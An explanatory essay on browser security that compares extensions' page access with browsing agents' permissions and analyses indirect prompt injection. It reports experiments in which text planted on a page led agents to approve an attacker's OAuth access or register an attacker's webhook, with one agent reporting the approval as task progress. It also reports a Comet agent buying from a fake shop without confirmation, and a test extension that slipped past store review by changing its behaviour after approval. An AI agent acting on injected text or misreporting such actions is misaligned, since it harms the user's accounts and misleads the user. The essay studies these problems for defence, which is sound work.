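In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) recorded the network traffic of ten popular AI assistants that run as extensions while asking the assistants to summarize pages and answer questions about them. Most sent page content to their makers' servers, including content from private pages such as health portals, but only Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms. It collected a Social Security number entered on an IRS refund page, two years after Nayak and colleagues had listed IRS.gov among the sites that left such numbers readable. Merlin was doing the task the researchers had given it, but summarizing a page does not normally require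 the user's Social Security number.

The newest figures, from 2026, come from developers' own declarations. Incogni, a company that sells data-removal services, reviewed 442 AI-powered Chrome extensions and found that 52% collect some user data, according to Help Net Security's *Grammarly and QuillBot are among widely used Chrome extensions*. According to tbreak, 11.5% collect authentication information, such as passwords and PINs. Declarations are weak evidence of what an extension does. Vekaria and colleagues found that the assistant Harpa sent health records and private messages to its maker's server, although its store page stated that it did not collect user data.

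### The store-review test

A password-reading extension passed the review that Google conducts before publishing extensions in the Chrome Web Store. Nayak and colleagues submitted it to test whether that review makes checks inside the page unnecessary. They presented it as an AI assistant offering ChatGPT-like help on any website, which gave it a plausible reason to request access to all sites.

The extension fetched the name of its target element from a server, so the researchers could have the server send the name of a harmless element during the review. They also switched off the server that would have received any data, kept the extension hidden from the public and removed it as soon as Google approved it.

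The acceptance of one submission shows a limit of review, though not how often review fails. A reviewer examines a program once and has to predict its behaviour from its code, but this extension's behaviour depended on an instruction that the server could change after approval. A browser that checked each access would not depend on that prediction. It could refuse any attempt to read a password field, whatever the server's instruction, provided the extension's permission excluded such fields.

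Later studies also found harmful extensions getting through store review. Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, examined 5,551 extensions with AI-related keywords that appeared in the Chrome store between January and mid-September 2025, and found 154 (2.8%) that were malicious and previously unreported. They counted redirecting searches as malicious, as well as stealing data, so the figure is not a measure of password theft. Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025*, got malicious test extensions through both Chrome's and Firefox's reviews, although Chrome's review flagged some risky behaviour, such as keystroke logging.

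Review is useful because it catches some harmful code before anyone installs it, but it doesn't reduce an approved extension's access to the page. When the Wisconsin team reported its test, Google acknowledged that the store contains malicious extensions and that limiting their number is difficult, according to Nayak and colleagues.

### A protected field and a browser alert

Nayak and colleagues proposed two repairs, one for websites and one for browsers.

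The researchers' fix for websites is a JavaScript library that hides a field's contents. It keeps the real password in private storage that the site's own code can use, and puts a masked value in the page for other scripts to read. To use it, developers load the library and add a short attribute to each field they want to protect. Features such as password-strength meters need some extra work.

This blocks reads of the field's value, but an extension can still record keystrokes as the user types or place a decoy field on top of the real one. The library watches for scripts that replace the protected field and warns the user, though the 2024 version still lists tampering with the whole element as a weakness. The field would also not stop extensions from reading the password in the outgoing request. The library protects users only on sites that install it.

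The repair stops password managers from saving passwords automatically, but the two versions of the paper differ on whether it also stops them from filling passwords in. The preprint states that filling still works, while the 2024 paper treats saving and filling as a single function that the repair affects.

The browser fix is to alert the user when a script accesses a password field. The researchers modified Chromium to log a message when a script selected a password field and another when the script read its value. This approach comes closer to complete mediation because the browser detects each access as it happens, on every website. However, the prototype only wrote to a log and covered one of the many functions that can select an element. Even a finished version would alert the user without blocking the access, and the extension might already have sent the password by the time the user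 saw the alert.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. The alert responds to any script that reads the password, including password managers and the scripts many sites run at login. Users who see a warning at every ordinary login would probably learn to ignore it. Nayak and colleagues' suggestion of reserving password fields for trusted extensions therefore seems more promising, because it would require permission for access instead of only notifying the user.

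Neither repair helps on the 1,100 sites that copy the password into the page source. An extension on those sites can take the HTML and find the password in it later, without selecting the password field.

### Keeping the real password out of the page

A newer fix avoids most of these problems by never putting the password in the page. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* builds on an idea Stock and Johns proposed about a decade earlier. The password manager fills the field with a random placeholder, and the browser substitutes the real password just before sending the request.

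Extensions can inspect outgoing requests, so the browser replaces the placeholder with the password only after the last point at which an extension can read the request's contents. A malicious extension can therefore read only the placeholder, both in the page and in the request. The browser also checks that the placeholder is in the expected field, that it matches exactly, and that the request is going to the origin for which the password manager saved the password.

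This last check prevents the browser from becoming a confused deputy that sends the password to a site the attacker chose. An attacker could still try to redirect the form to a page on the same site that displays what it receives, and then read the password there. To prevent this, Gautam and colleagues recommend that the manager also remember the exact address each password should be sent to.

They built the repair into Firefox and the password manager Bitwarden and tried it on 573 login pages. On 554 of them (97%), the browser sent the same login request as an unmodified Firefox. The other 19 sites process the password in the page before sending it, for example by computing a scrambled version called a hash. These sites would process the placeholder instead, so users would have to type their passwords there. The swap took about 0.44 seconds per login.

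Password managers could still fill in passwords, but their makers would have to support the new interface. The tested version relies on Manifest V2. Gautam and colleagues outline a design for Manifest V3 in which the browser would check whether a swap is safe, without the manager's second check.

The repair protects a password that the manager fills in, but any extension with access to the page can still read a password typed by hand or a card number typed on the checkout page.

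## What a browsing agent may read and do

Like a browser extension, a browsing agent with access to the checkout page can read a card number typed there. The extension's script runs inside the page, whereas the agent's model works from a copy of the page that the surrounding software supplies. That software also carries out the actions the model chooses.

### One turn of the loop

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) divides a browsing agent into a language model and a runtime, the ordinary program that connects the model to the browser. Suppose a customer types, "Order what is in my basket and send it to my home." The runtime captures the current tab as a screenshot, text or both. The model then picks one of a fixed set of actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or going to an address, and supplies details such as which element to click. The runtime performs the action, and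 these steps repeat until the order is complete.

In text form, part of the checkout page might reach the model like this:

```
[14] text field: card number
[15] button: place order
[16] text: "Arrived in two days, very happy with it"
```

Some runtimes take the page's text from the accessibility tree, a version of the page that browsers build for screen readers and similar tools. To place an order, the model returns a command such as `click [15]`. A model that works from screenshots instead returns the coordinates of a point on the screen, as Iqbal explains.

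When the runtime clicks the button, the agent acts with the authority of the customer's session. Meng and colleagues call this authority "ambient" because it comes with the signed-in browser, whatever the task.

Some browser safeguards depend on a person being present. Iqbal notes that browsers allow certain operations, such as opening a pop-up, only after the user has interacted with the page. They also display the site's origin in the address bar, where a person might notice that it is wrong. Neither safeguard works as intended when the agent clicks and the user is not watching.

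### Reading and form-filling on the checkout page

For the customer's order, the agent needs these accesses:

N = {(agent, read, basket and total), (agent, type, address and card fields), (agent, click, order button)}

A product that only summarizes pages needs permission to read them, while one that places orders also needs permission to type and click. On a checkout page, each of these permissions covers much more than the task needs.

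Permission to read a page covers the whole page. On a shopping site, if the runtime sends the page as text, the model receives the reviews and account settings along with the basket. It also receives the card number if the runtime includes what the customer has typed into the fields. If the runtime sends a screenshot, the model receives whatever is on the screen. As of 29 November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that screenshots capture everything visible in a tab where Claude is working and become part of the conversation.

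An extension's script can read content the customer would have to scroll to see, and it can read a password that the page displays as dots. A screenshot reveals neither, but it does include the advertisement frame. The same-origin policy keeps the shop's scripts from reading that frame, and an extension limited to shop.example cannot read it either.

The copy may also remain after the visit ends. Anthropic saves side-panel sessions to the user's history, where they can be reopened on other devices, and it may keep the screenshot that an automated safety check has examined. Removing the agent's access to the shop later would not by itself delete those records.

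A form-filling grant sounds as if it covers only the address and card fields, but an agent also has to click to submit a form. If the grant allows clicks anywhere on the page, it covers the order button and the account settings too. Meng and colleagues give the example of an email page, where the same click action can open a message or delete it, depending on where the click lands. The two grants together come to:

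G = {(agent, read, whole page), (agent, type or click, any element of the page)}

This is almost the same access the review checker had, but the agent needs more of it because it has to fill in the card field and press the order button.

An agent that can both read and act can also carry information from one place to another. As of April 2026, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent can share information from the user's chat with websites, a particular risk when the chat draws on connected apps such as Gmail. An agent could therefore type something it read in an email into a shop's form, and each step would look normal on its own.

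### Permissions in current products

The companies that make browsing agents limit these grants in different ways. The table gives the main settings for four products.

| Product and date | Websites | Signed-in sites | How long access lasts | Saved passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome, auto browse (April 2026) | A broad range | Those in the user's own Chrome | Permission to sign in to a site lasts until the user removes it | Google Password Manager does not share them with Gemini |
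| Claude in Chrome (August and November 2026) | Most sites, with some categories blocked | Those in the Chrome profile the user chooses | One action, or until the user revokes access to the site | 1Password can fill them in without showing them to Claude |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser (November 2026) | Asks before each new site by default | Only those the user signs in to there | A sign-in lasts until it expires or the user clears it | Cannot use those in the user's own browser |
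| OpenAI's Dots (December 2026) | Set in the cloud browser's menu | Those the user approves | A sign-in lasts until it expires or the user clears it | 1Password does not show them to the model |

The products differ most in whose browser session they use. Gemini in Chrome works in the user's existing browser, so the user may already be signed in to sites when a task starts. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), by a member of Chrome's security team, gives this as the reason a compromised agent could do severe harm. Claude in Chrome is an extension in the user's browser, and Anthropic recommends running it in a separate profile without access to accounts such as banking or healthcare.

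OpenAI offers both browsers that keep their own state and access to a user's existing Chrome profile. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, as of 28 November 2026, says that the cloud browser runs on a remote computer with its own cookies and doesn't use sign-ins from the customer's device. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, from July 2026, describes a second browser that also keeps its own state, and directs users to a Chrome extension when a task needs their existing profile, open tabs and signed-in sessions. OpenAI's earlier browser, Atlas, had a logged-out mode in which the agent used no existing cookies. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026.

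A separate browser fits least privilege better because it starts without any signed-in sessions. If the customer signs in only to the shop, an agent that misbehaves can't use the customer's email or bank account. The customer has to sign in again for each site, but OpenAI reduces repeat sign-ins by keeping the session for later tasks. After months of use, the cloud browser could therefore hold nearly as many sessions as the customer's own browser.

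#### Which sites, and for how long

By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks for approval before it opens a new site. Customers can instead choose "Auto approve", in which ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe, or "Always allow", which OpenAI does not recommend. They can also allow or block individual sites.

Claude in Chrome has three modes, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* as of 30 August 2026. In "Manually approve", the customer can allow a single action or every action on a site. In "Automatically approve", Claude checks each of its own actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. In "Skip all approvals", Claude acts without automatic checks. "Automatically approve" is the default in the newer side panel, which Anthropic calls Cowork.

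Anthropic also lists actions that always need the customer's explicit permission, such as granting authorizations, and others that Claude may not take, such as making purchases. Claude in Chrome should therefore refuse to press the order button, even if the customer has allowed every action on the shop's site. The guide applies these limits in every mode, but in "Skip all approvals" they seem to depend on the model following its rules, since there is no automatic check as a backup. Complete mediation requires a check that the program holding the access cannot skip.

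One setting turns all browsing by Gemini in Chrome on or off. According to the April 2026 help page, Gemini may use a broad range of sites, but Chrome limits each task to the sites it classifies as relevant.

#### Sign-ins and saved passwords

With the customer's permission, Google Password Manager can sign Gemini in to a site without sharing the password with it. Parker had described the same separation in December 2025. Chrome keeps a list of the sites the customer has permitted, and each permission lasts until the customer deletes the site from the list.

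In the cloud browser, the customer types the username and password into a secure form, which sends them directly to the remote browser without showing them to the model. An undated OpenAI help page on ChatGPT agent describes another method, in which the customer takes control of the browser to sign in and the software captures no screenshots until the customer returns control.

Password managers can also control logins for agents from several companies. In October 2026, 1Password described a service that works with Claude, ChatGPT Work, Dots and Meta's Muse. The agent asks for a login when it reaches a sign-in page, and the customer approves or denies the request in 1Password.

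Dots are OpenAI's always-on personal agents. In October 2026, *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) reported that Voorhees's dot at first had access only to its own virtual computer and asked for more access when his tasks required it. On 2 December, OpenAI let dots sign in to websites with saved logins. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) lists ChatGPT's own password manager and 1Password as the sources of these logins, and *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (Xcelcor, 2026) adds the password managers on iPhones and Android phones.

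Xcelcor, citing OpenAI's help pages, reports that the customer approves a login once and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. The website normally decides when a session expires, so a shop that keeps its customers signed in for a year would do the same for the dot. The customer can end the session sooner by clearing the site's cookies. OpenAI leaves the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money, to the customer.

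None of these arrangements covers other saved details, such as a card number. Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, can also fill those in. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation. Hiding passwords from the model would not have prevented this, because the fake shop needed only the card.

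### Extensions and agents compared

| | Browser extension | Browsing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the access | A program written by the extension's developer | An AI company's software, acting on a model's choices |
| Unit of access | One or more websites, with everything on their pages | Usually a website with everything on its pages, plus separate rules for some actions |
| Duration | Until the user removes or restricts it, or temporarily after a click | One action, one task, or until the user revokes it or the sign-in expires |
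| Time of check | When a page loads or the extension injects a script | Before a new site, before each action, or hardly at all, depending on the product and mode |
| Who can change the program's behaviour | The developer, or someone who takes over the developer's account or server | The AI company, the user with each request, and sometimes whoever wrote the text on a page |

Here too, permission covers the whole page, and none of the settings described above lets the customer show an agent the basket and total while hiding the reviews or the card field. Claude in Chrome takes a screenshot of the active tab as soon as the customer opens the side panel. Anthropic advises customers not to open the panel while sensitive information is on the screen. The customer therefore has to remember to keep the panel closed when the card number is showing, much as users of extensions have to remember which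 sites an extension can access.

Products control actions more finely than reading. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate rules for purchases, downloads or messages, but once the customer has approved a site, the agent can generally read any page it opens there. Reading changes nothing on the site, but it can expose an address or a medical record to the AI company, and the agent could later disclose what it read.

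Browsing agents can also have standing access. "Always allow actions on this site" works much like an extension's host permission for one site, and "Always allow" in the cloud browser works like permission for all sites. Anthropic recommends the single-site option only for sites the customer completely trusts, because Claude may take unintended actions across the site. On shop.example, trusting the shop would not be enough, because strangers write the reviews. Saved sign-ins also rely on the remembered result of an earlier check.

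Agents ask for access at a better time than extensions do. When a customer installs an extension, Chrome by default gives it access to every site it requests, before the customer has used it on any of them. An agent that asks at each new site lets the customer decide with a particular task in mind. If the customer asked for a kettle and the agent asks to open a webmail site, the customer has some reason to be suspicious. How well people use such prompts is a separate question.

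An agent that needs approval for every action also comes closer to complete mediation than any extension does, at least for typing and clicking. With automatic approval, a reviewer still checks each action before it happens, but it checks whether the action seems safe, while complete mediation requires checking whether the access belongs to G. The reviewer can therefore allow an access that the task did not need.

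Keeping saved passwords from the model is a clear improvement over the access extensions get, since an extension that can access a login page can usually read the password there. A model that has never received a password can't repeat it in a chat or type it into a fake login page. This protection could still fail if a site copies passwords into its HTML and the agent's runtime sends the model the raw HTML of the login page.

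Having the customer sign in protects the password more than the account, because the agent can then use the account without knowing the password. Some sites require the password again before a sensitive change, which would stop the agent, but few shops are likely to require it before showing an order history.

The last row of the table shows another difference. Whoever controls an extension's code or server determines its behaviour, but a sentence in a customer review may also change what an agent does, even if the reviewer has no relationship with the AI company or the user.

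### A job that changes with every request

Least privilege is also harder to specify for an agent than for the review checker, because the agent's needs change with each request.

Let N(t) be the set of accesses that task *t* needs. If the customer grants access once, at installation, the agent can complete every task only if the grant contains N(t) for all of them. The smallest grant that works is the union of these sets:

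G = N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ N(t₃) ∪ …

Take three requests a customer might make on the checkout page, counting each kind of access once:

| Task | Accesses needed | Accesses in G that the task does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Order the item | Read the basket and total, fill in the address, fill in the card, press the order button | 2 |
| Change the password | Change the account settings | 5 |
| Summarize the reviews | Read the reviews | 5 |

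The union contains six accesses, so an agent granted all of them to summarize the reviews could also spend the customer's money and change the password. If the customer left the order button out of the grant, the summary would be safer but the order would fail. A fixed grant is therefore too wide for some tasks or too narrow for others, unless all the tasks need the same accesses. Adding a fourth task may enlarge G but can't shrink it, and the review summary still needs only one access. The more kinds of work an agent can do, the more unneeded access a fixed grant gives it during each one.

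The argument depends on the range of jobs a tool can do, so it also applies to some extensions. The AI assistants that Vekaria and colleagues tested answer questions about any page, which makes their permissions hard to write in advance too. A company could write permissions in advance for an agent that only orders groceries from one shop, but the main products are much more general. Google's April 2026 examples for Gemini in Chrome include booking hotels, researching job markets and fetching receipts, and OpenAI's November examples for the cloud browser include comparing utility plans and reconciling invoices.

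One way to limit a browsing agent's access is to set its permissions separately for each task. Claude in Chrome's older side panel did something like this in its manual mode. Claude drew up a plan naming the websites it would use and its approach, and the customer approved or changed the plan before work began. Claude then had to ask before using any other site. In the Cowork panel, Claude doesn't make such a plan. It asks about individual actions in manual mode, but automatic mode is the default.

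A plan made at the start is limited because the request often doesn't determine what the agent will need. For example, "Find flights that match my plans" doesn't specify an airline. The agent finds useful sites by reading search results and following links, so N(t) becomes clear only during the task. The initial grant can be broad enough to cover whatever the agent might need, or it can expand as the agent works. If it expands in response to what the agent reads, people who write web pages have some influence over which permissions the agent requests.

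Even a complete list of what an agent needs can be hard to express as permissions. Meng and colleagues use the example of an agent that may check out on Amazon only if the total is below $50. The agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule allowing it to click at the point (246, 1023) would be meaningless, because that point may be the order button on one screen and a review on another. Android avoids this problem by having app developers choose from a list of named permissions. A browsing agent has only the user's description of the task, with no such list and no app developer to choose from it.

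Some agents now start tasks without a new request from the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for 25 August 2026 describe tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives. The customer writes the instructions in advance, but the email's sender determines when the task runs and supplies some of what the agent reads. Google (2026) announced plans in May to connect auto browse to Gemini Spark, an agent that runs around the clock.

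Dots go further because they also look for work themselves. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, a dot finds, without being asked to watch the price, that a television its user bought a few weeks earlier is now 300 dollars cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

An agent may need long-lasting access for some tasks. To compare a shop's prices over several weeks, it has to visit the shop repeatedly, and it may need to stay signed in to see what the user paid. It needs to read the order history and the current price, and later to submit one refund form. But the session that lets it read the order history also lets it place new orders, and a permission to sign in doesn't distinguish between the two.

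## How text on a page can direct an agent's authority

An agent signed in to a shop can read the order history or place an order, and the model chooses between them partly based on what it has just read. An extension's code determines what it does, so an attacker can misuse the review checker's access only by writing a malicious extension, buying the existing one, or breaking into its developer's account or server. A sentence in a customer review can make a browsing agent press the wrong button, even if the agent comes from an honest company and its software is unaltered.

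Browser extensions carry some of the same risk. A hostile page can exploit a bug in an extension, and AI assistants that run as extensions also use a model to read page text. But a developer can fix a bug, whereas reading text and choosing an action from it is how an agent normally works.

### Who can write the text

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways an attacker can put content in front of an agent: running a whole website, such as a fake shop; posting on a site the user trusts, for example by writing a review; or controlling a third-party frame on such a site, such as an advertisement. The checkout page is open to the last two, through its reviews and the frame from ads.example. Hossen adds shared documents, support tickets and knowledge bases, and *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) adds product listings written by marketplace sellers.

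The attacker doesn't need access to the shop's server, the customer's computer or the AI company. Posting a hostile review takes little more effort than posting an honest one, and the review can reach every agent that opens the page. Villa and Tan also consider attackers who work out an agent's task, for instance from web tracking, and write text to suit it. Injected text gives the attacker less reliable control than a malicious extension would, because it only makes an action more likely, whereas an extension's code runs as written.

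### The source of a request

Complete mediation, as defined in 1975, needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Consider two tasks on the checkout page. In one, the customer asks the agent to order the item, and the agent presses the order button. In the other, the customer asks for a summary of the reviews, and a reviewer has posted text that leads the agent to press the same button. Written as four items, both requests are:

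(agent, click, order button, now)

A check that uses only these four items must either allow both the customer's order and the reviewer's or block both. Even if the browser ran this check before every click, it would not achieve complete mediation, because the check establishes only that the agent may press the button. The reviewer, who chose the click, has no right to order anything from the customer's account.

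To tell the two requests apart, the check needs a fifth item:

(who, on whose instruction, operation, object, when)

The browser cannot reliably determine whether the customer chose the details of an action, because it receives a click from the agent's runtime in the customer's session. The shop's server has even less information, since it receives a request with the customer's cookies and may have no indication that an agent was involved. Hossen writes that services have treated a valid session as evidence that the account holder chose the details of a request, and that this inference fails when an agent is acting in the session.

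*ACLs don't* argues more generally that access control lists, which record who may use each object, cannot give correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because information needed for the decision is lost as messages pass between them. On the checkout page, the reviewer influences the agent, but the agent's request to the shop contains no information about the reviewer.

Hardy's compiler had the same problem. He noticed that its code was correct when his colleagues wrote it and became wrong only when the staff gave the compiler its extra licence. Likewise, an agent that summarizes reviews can do little harm if it has no session and cannot click, but it becomes dangerous when the user lets it act in a signed-in browser, even if the model and the reviews stay the same.

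Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to an agent. The compiler wrote statistics in one part of its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separate parts for the customer's wishes and the reviewer's. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe how an agent chooses its action at step *t*:

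aₜ ~ f(p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here *p* is the user's request, *Tr* is the record of the agent's earlier actions and what it saw after each, and *M* is its stored memory. The model *f* turns these into probabilities for the next action, and the agent samples an action from them. The customer's words enter through *p* and the reviewer's through *Tr*, but the result is a single action that doesn't show whose words led to it.

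Siu and colleagues define two ideal functions, one that traces an action to the instructions behind it and one that traces each input to its source. They do not claim that anyone can build either one perfectly, because the information has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

Even perfect tracing would not settle every case, because a stranger's text is sometimes supposed to affect what the agent does. A customer who asks for the kettle with the best reviews wants the reviews to influence the choice. Siu and colleagues therefore reject definitions that count every instruction found in a document or web page as an attack. They say an indirect prompt injection occurs when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorized source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A reviewer who gets the agent to change the customer's password is therefore attacking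 it, while one who praises a kettle is not. Villa and Tan likewise set aside fake reviews that only promote a product, which they regard as a moderation problem older than web agents.

A system can also skip the tracing and assume that an attacker chooses the model's output whenever its input contains untrusted text, as Zverev and colleagues do in their tests. David C reports a similar rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party should have only that party's privileges. An agent that had read a stranger's review could then do only what a stranger may do at the shop, so it couldn't order from the customer's account. The rule is safe, but it also stops the agent from buying the best-reviewed kettle when the customer asks for it.

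Least privilege can make up for part of the missing information. The summary task requires only permission to read the reviews, so a browser that enforced that limit would block a click on the order button regardless of who prompted it. This protection is weaker when the customer's task requires the same button the attacker wants the agent to press.

### An access approval the task never mentioned

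Hossen tested whether text on a page could lead an agent to approve, in its user's place, another company's application for access to the user's account. Many services have an approval screen for granting this access, usually based on a standard called OAuth. Attackers already exploit these screens through consent phishing, in which they register an application and lure people into pressing the real approval button.

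In the first scenario, the user asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. The attacker had added a two-sentence note to that page. The note described an access review as an unfinished part of the work, without telling the model to disregard its task. A link led to the service's approval screen, which had a different origin. On that screen, an application called Billing Export Helper requested access to the user's account, and the identifier for that access contained the word "privileged".

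In the second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete whatever setup tasks were pending in an integration guide. The attacker's text in the guide supplied a web address to register as a webhook, an address where a service automatically sends notices of account events. Registering it would send the account's billing events to the attacker. The user's request did not name an address.

Hossen ran the agents in June 2026 using browser-use, an open-source framework, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 as the model. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent sent a request that the user's task had not authorized.

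| Test | Model | Runs | Unauthorized request sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, user asks for a summary | Both | 53 | 53 |
| Attack, user delegates setup work | Both | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless note in place of the attack | Both | 92 | 0 |
| Summary attack, with a written policy for the model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 7 |
| User and page name different accounts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| User and page name different accounts | GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 |

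The main result, shown in the first two rows, is that the agent completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs without a defence. It moved from the origin it was reading to another where the user was signed in. The same-origin policy did not stop it because that policy restricts scripts. In the example Hossen prints, the agent used its final answer to report the approval to the user as progress on the task.

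The effects of both actions also outlast the agent's session. An application approved in this way can keep its access even after the user signs the agent out, so a time limit on the agent's access would not undo the damage.

The two scenarios test different kinds of excess access. The summary task needed only to read a page, so approving an application was clearly outside N, and read-only permission would have prevented the approval. The setup task could reasonably include registering a webhook, and only the address was wrong. Limiting the agent to registering webhooks would not have prevented this unless the permission also specified the address. Similarly, Hardy's compiler needed to write to the file STAT, and the customer could have told it to overwrite that file.

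Hossen counts the webhook registrations as unauthorized because the user delegated the work without choosing where the billing events should go. One could object that the user had told the agent to do what the guide listed, and that a human assistant might well have entered the same address. The 20 webhook runs are therefore weaker evidence than the 53 approvals that an agent departed from its task. They still show that whoever writes a page can choose where a signed-in user's data goes.

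The 92 runs with a harmless note support the conclusion that the attacker's text caused the requests. A server-side check was active in 73 of these runs, but it could only reject requests after an agent sent them, and the agents sent none. A more important weakness is that in the 72 summary-scenario runs, the harmless page had no link to the approval screen. The other 20 runs are stronger evidence, because the guide still linked to the webhook settings and no agent registered anything.

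The attacker's text could also influence the user through the agent. In 53 further runs of the summary attack, the server-side check blocked the approval, but in 49 of them the agent's final answer still listed approving the access review as a next step. A user who followed this advice would press the button personally, and the service would have good reason to treat the approval as genuine.

Hossen used one note per scenario and repeated the runs on nearly identical pages, and 55 of the 73 runs used Claude Haiku 4.5. The result of 73 out of 73 therefore does not show how often such attacks succeed in general. Smaller tests on another version of the pages gave more varied results. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, approved the access in 4 of 10 runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 approved it in all 10. With a less direct note in small print, the counts fell to 0 for GPT-5.4 and 4 for Claude Haiku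 4.5.

The setting also favoured the attacker. Hossen ran all the websites on a test server that had no login step and did not ask the user to sign in again before the approval. A real service might require a password or an administrator's consent at that point. The agent's basic prompt contained nothing about security, whereas commercial products add their own safeguards, which other researchers have tested. For example, Anthropic's rules for Claude in Chrome require Claude to get the user's explicit permission before granting an authorization.

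### A written policy and a mismatched account

Hossen also used the agent's prompt to tell the model that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize approvals and access changes. With this policy, Claude Haiku 4.5 still completed 7 of 10 attacks in the summary scenario and sent no request in the other three. It also completed 9 of 10 approvals that the user had requested.

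The policy was right, so its wording is probably not the main problem. The model received the policy, the user's task and the attacker's note as text, and had to infer how they related. The note described the approval as a step in the user's task, so the model could follow the note while appearing to do what the user wanted.

The same policy seemed to work much better on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. In that version, the page's code labelled the note as untrusted, the web addresses named the parties' roles, and the approval screen used standard OAuth terms. Because these differences were tested together, it is unclear which of them helped the model. A real attacker would have no reason to label a note as untrusted, so the 7 of 10 result seems closer to what a user could expect. Both figures are rough because each comes from only ten runs, with 95% confidence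 intervals of about 35% to 93% for the 7 of 10 result and 0.3% to 45% for the 1 of 10 result.

In the last test, the user authorized the agent to approve Billing Export Helper's access to the Billing Workspace Archive account, but the approval screen requested access to a different account, Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for Billing Workspace in all five runs, and the server-side check rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 submitted no approvals in eight runs, and it reported the mismatch in its final answers.

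GPT-5.5 could therefore compare the user's request with the page when both named an account. Yet it approved access in all eight of its runs of the summary attack, where the user had mentioned no application or account. This may be because a contradiction is easier for a model to notice than a missing permission. If so, naming the exact account or amount would give users some protection, but only for actions they thought to mention. The protection also depends on the model, since Claude Haiku 4.5 failed at the same comparison.

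### Request forgery, clickjacking and cross-site scripting

Websites have defences against attackers who misuse a signed-in browser. Zverev and colleagues assume that these defences work and that the websites are well configured, but they still have to deal with prompt injection because it targets the agent.

Cross-site request forgery is closest in structure to Hossen's attack. *Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* traces it to the web's design assumption that every request from a browser reflects its user's intention. If a customer who is signed in to a bank visits a malicious site, a hidden form on that site can make the bank pay the attacker, because the browser adds the customer's cookies to the request. A flaw of this type in Gmail, reported in 2007, let a malicious site add a filter that forwarded a user's email to someone else.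 Like the webhook in Hossen's experiment, the filter would keep sending out data after the visit.

*Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) explains the main defences. The most popular is a secret token that is hard to guess. The server puts the token in its own form and rejects requests that arrive without it. The same-origin policy stops other sites from reading the token. A server can also check a header, added by the browser, that identifies the site a request came from.

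Both methods establish which page produced the request. This is enough to stop a hidden form attack, because the attacker's page produced the request. But as Hossen points out, an agent opens the service's real page and submits its real form, so the request has the correct token and comes from the correct site. Neither the token nor the header shows that the attacker influenced the decision to submit the form.

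The browser-based defence proposed in *Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks* would probably fail for a similar reason. It infers from how a request was triggered whether the user intended it, and removes the login cookies if the request seems unintended. An agent's click on the real button would look much like the user's own.

Clickjacking is an even closer parallel, because it also uses the real button. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* describes an attacker's page that places a transparent frame from another site over a game. When the user tries to click on the game, the click lands on a button in the frame and might start a webcam recording. Tokens do not help, since the request comes from the site's own page. Websites can instead refuse to appear inside another site's frame, but this defense does not apply when an agent opens the page in an ordinary tab.

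The Waterken essay proposes putting an unguessable secret in the address of every page that has a privileged button, so that other sites cannot send the user there. This would do little against Hossen's first attack, because an application that asks for access must be able to send people to the approval screen. On a settings page, the secret would block an attacker's direct link, but an agent could still reach the page through the service's own menus, as the user would.

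The other half of the problem, how the attacker's content gets onto a trusted page, resembles cross-site scripting. Villa and Tan call the agent version "cross-site prompting". In both attacks, someone posts content on a legitimate website, and that content directs actions taken with the authority of whoever visits the page. Websites prevent cross-site scripting by removing code from what users post and by confining advertisers' scripts to isolated frames.

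Neither removing code nor isolating frames works for text that an agent reads, according to Villa and Tan. An injected instruction is ordinary language or an image, so there is no code to remove. A filter would have to separate harmful instructions from the normal ones that fill reviews, such as advice to check the size before ordering. An isolated frame keeps an advertiser's script away from the shop's page, but the model still reads the advertisement's words together with the shop's.

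David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field meant for data. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which mark the user's entry as data so the database never runs it as a command. This is reliable because a database processes commands and data differently. A language model does not separate the two, so marking text as data may make an attack harder but does not rule it out. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases, since attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

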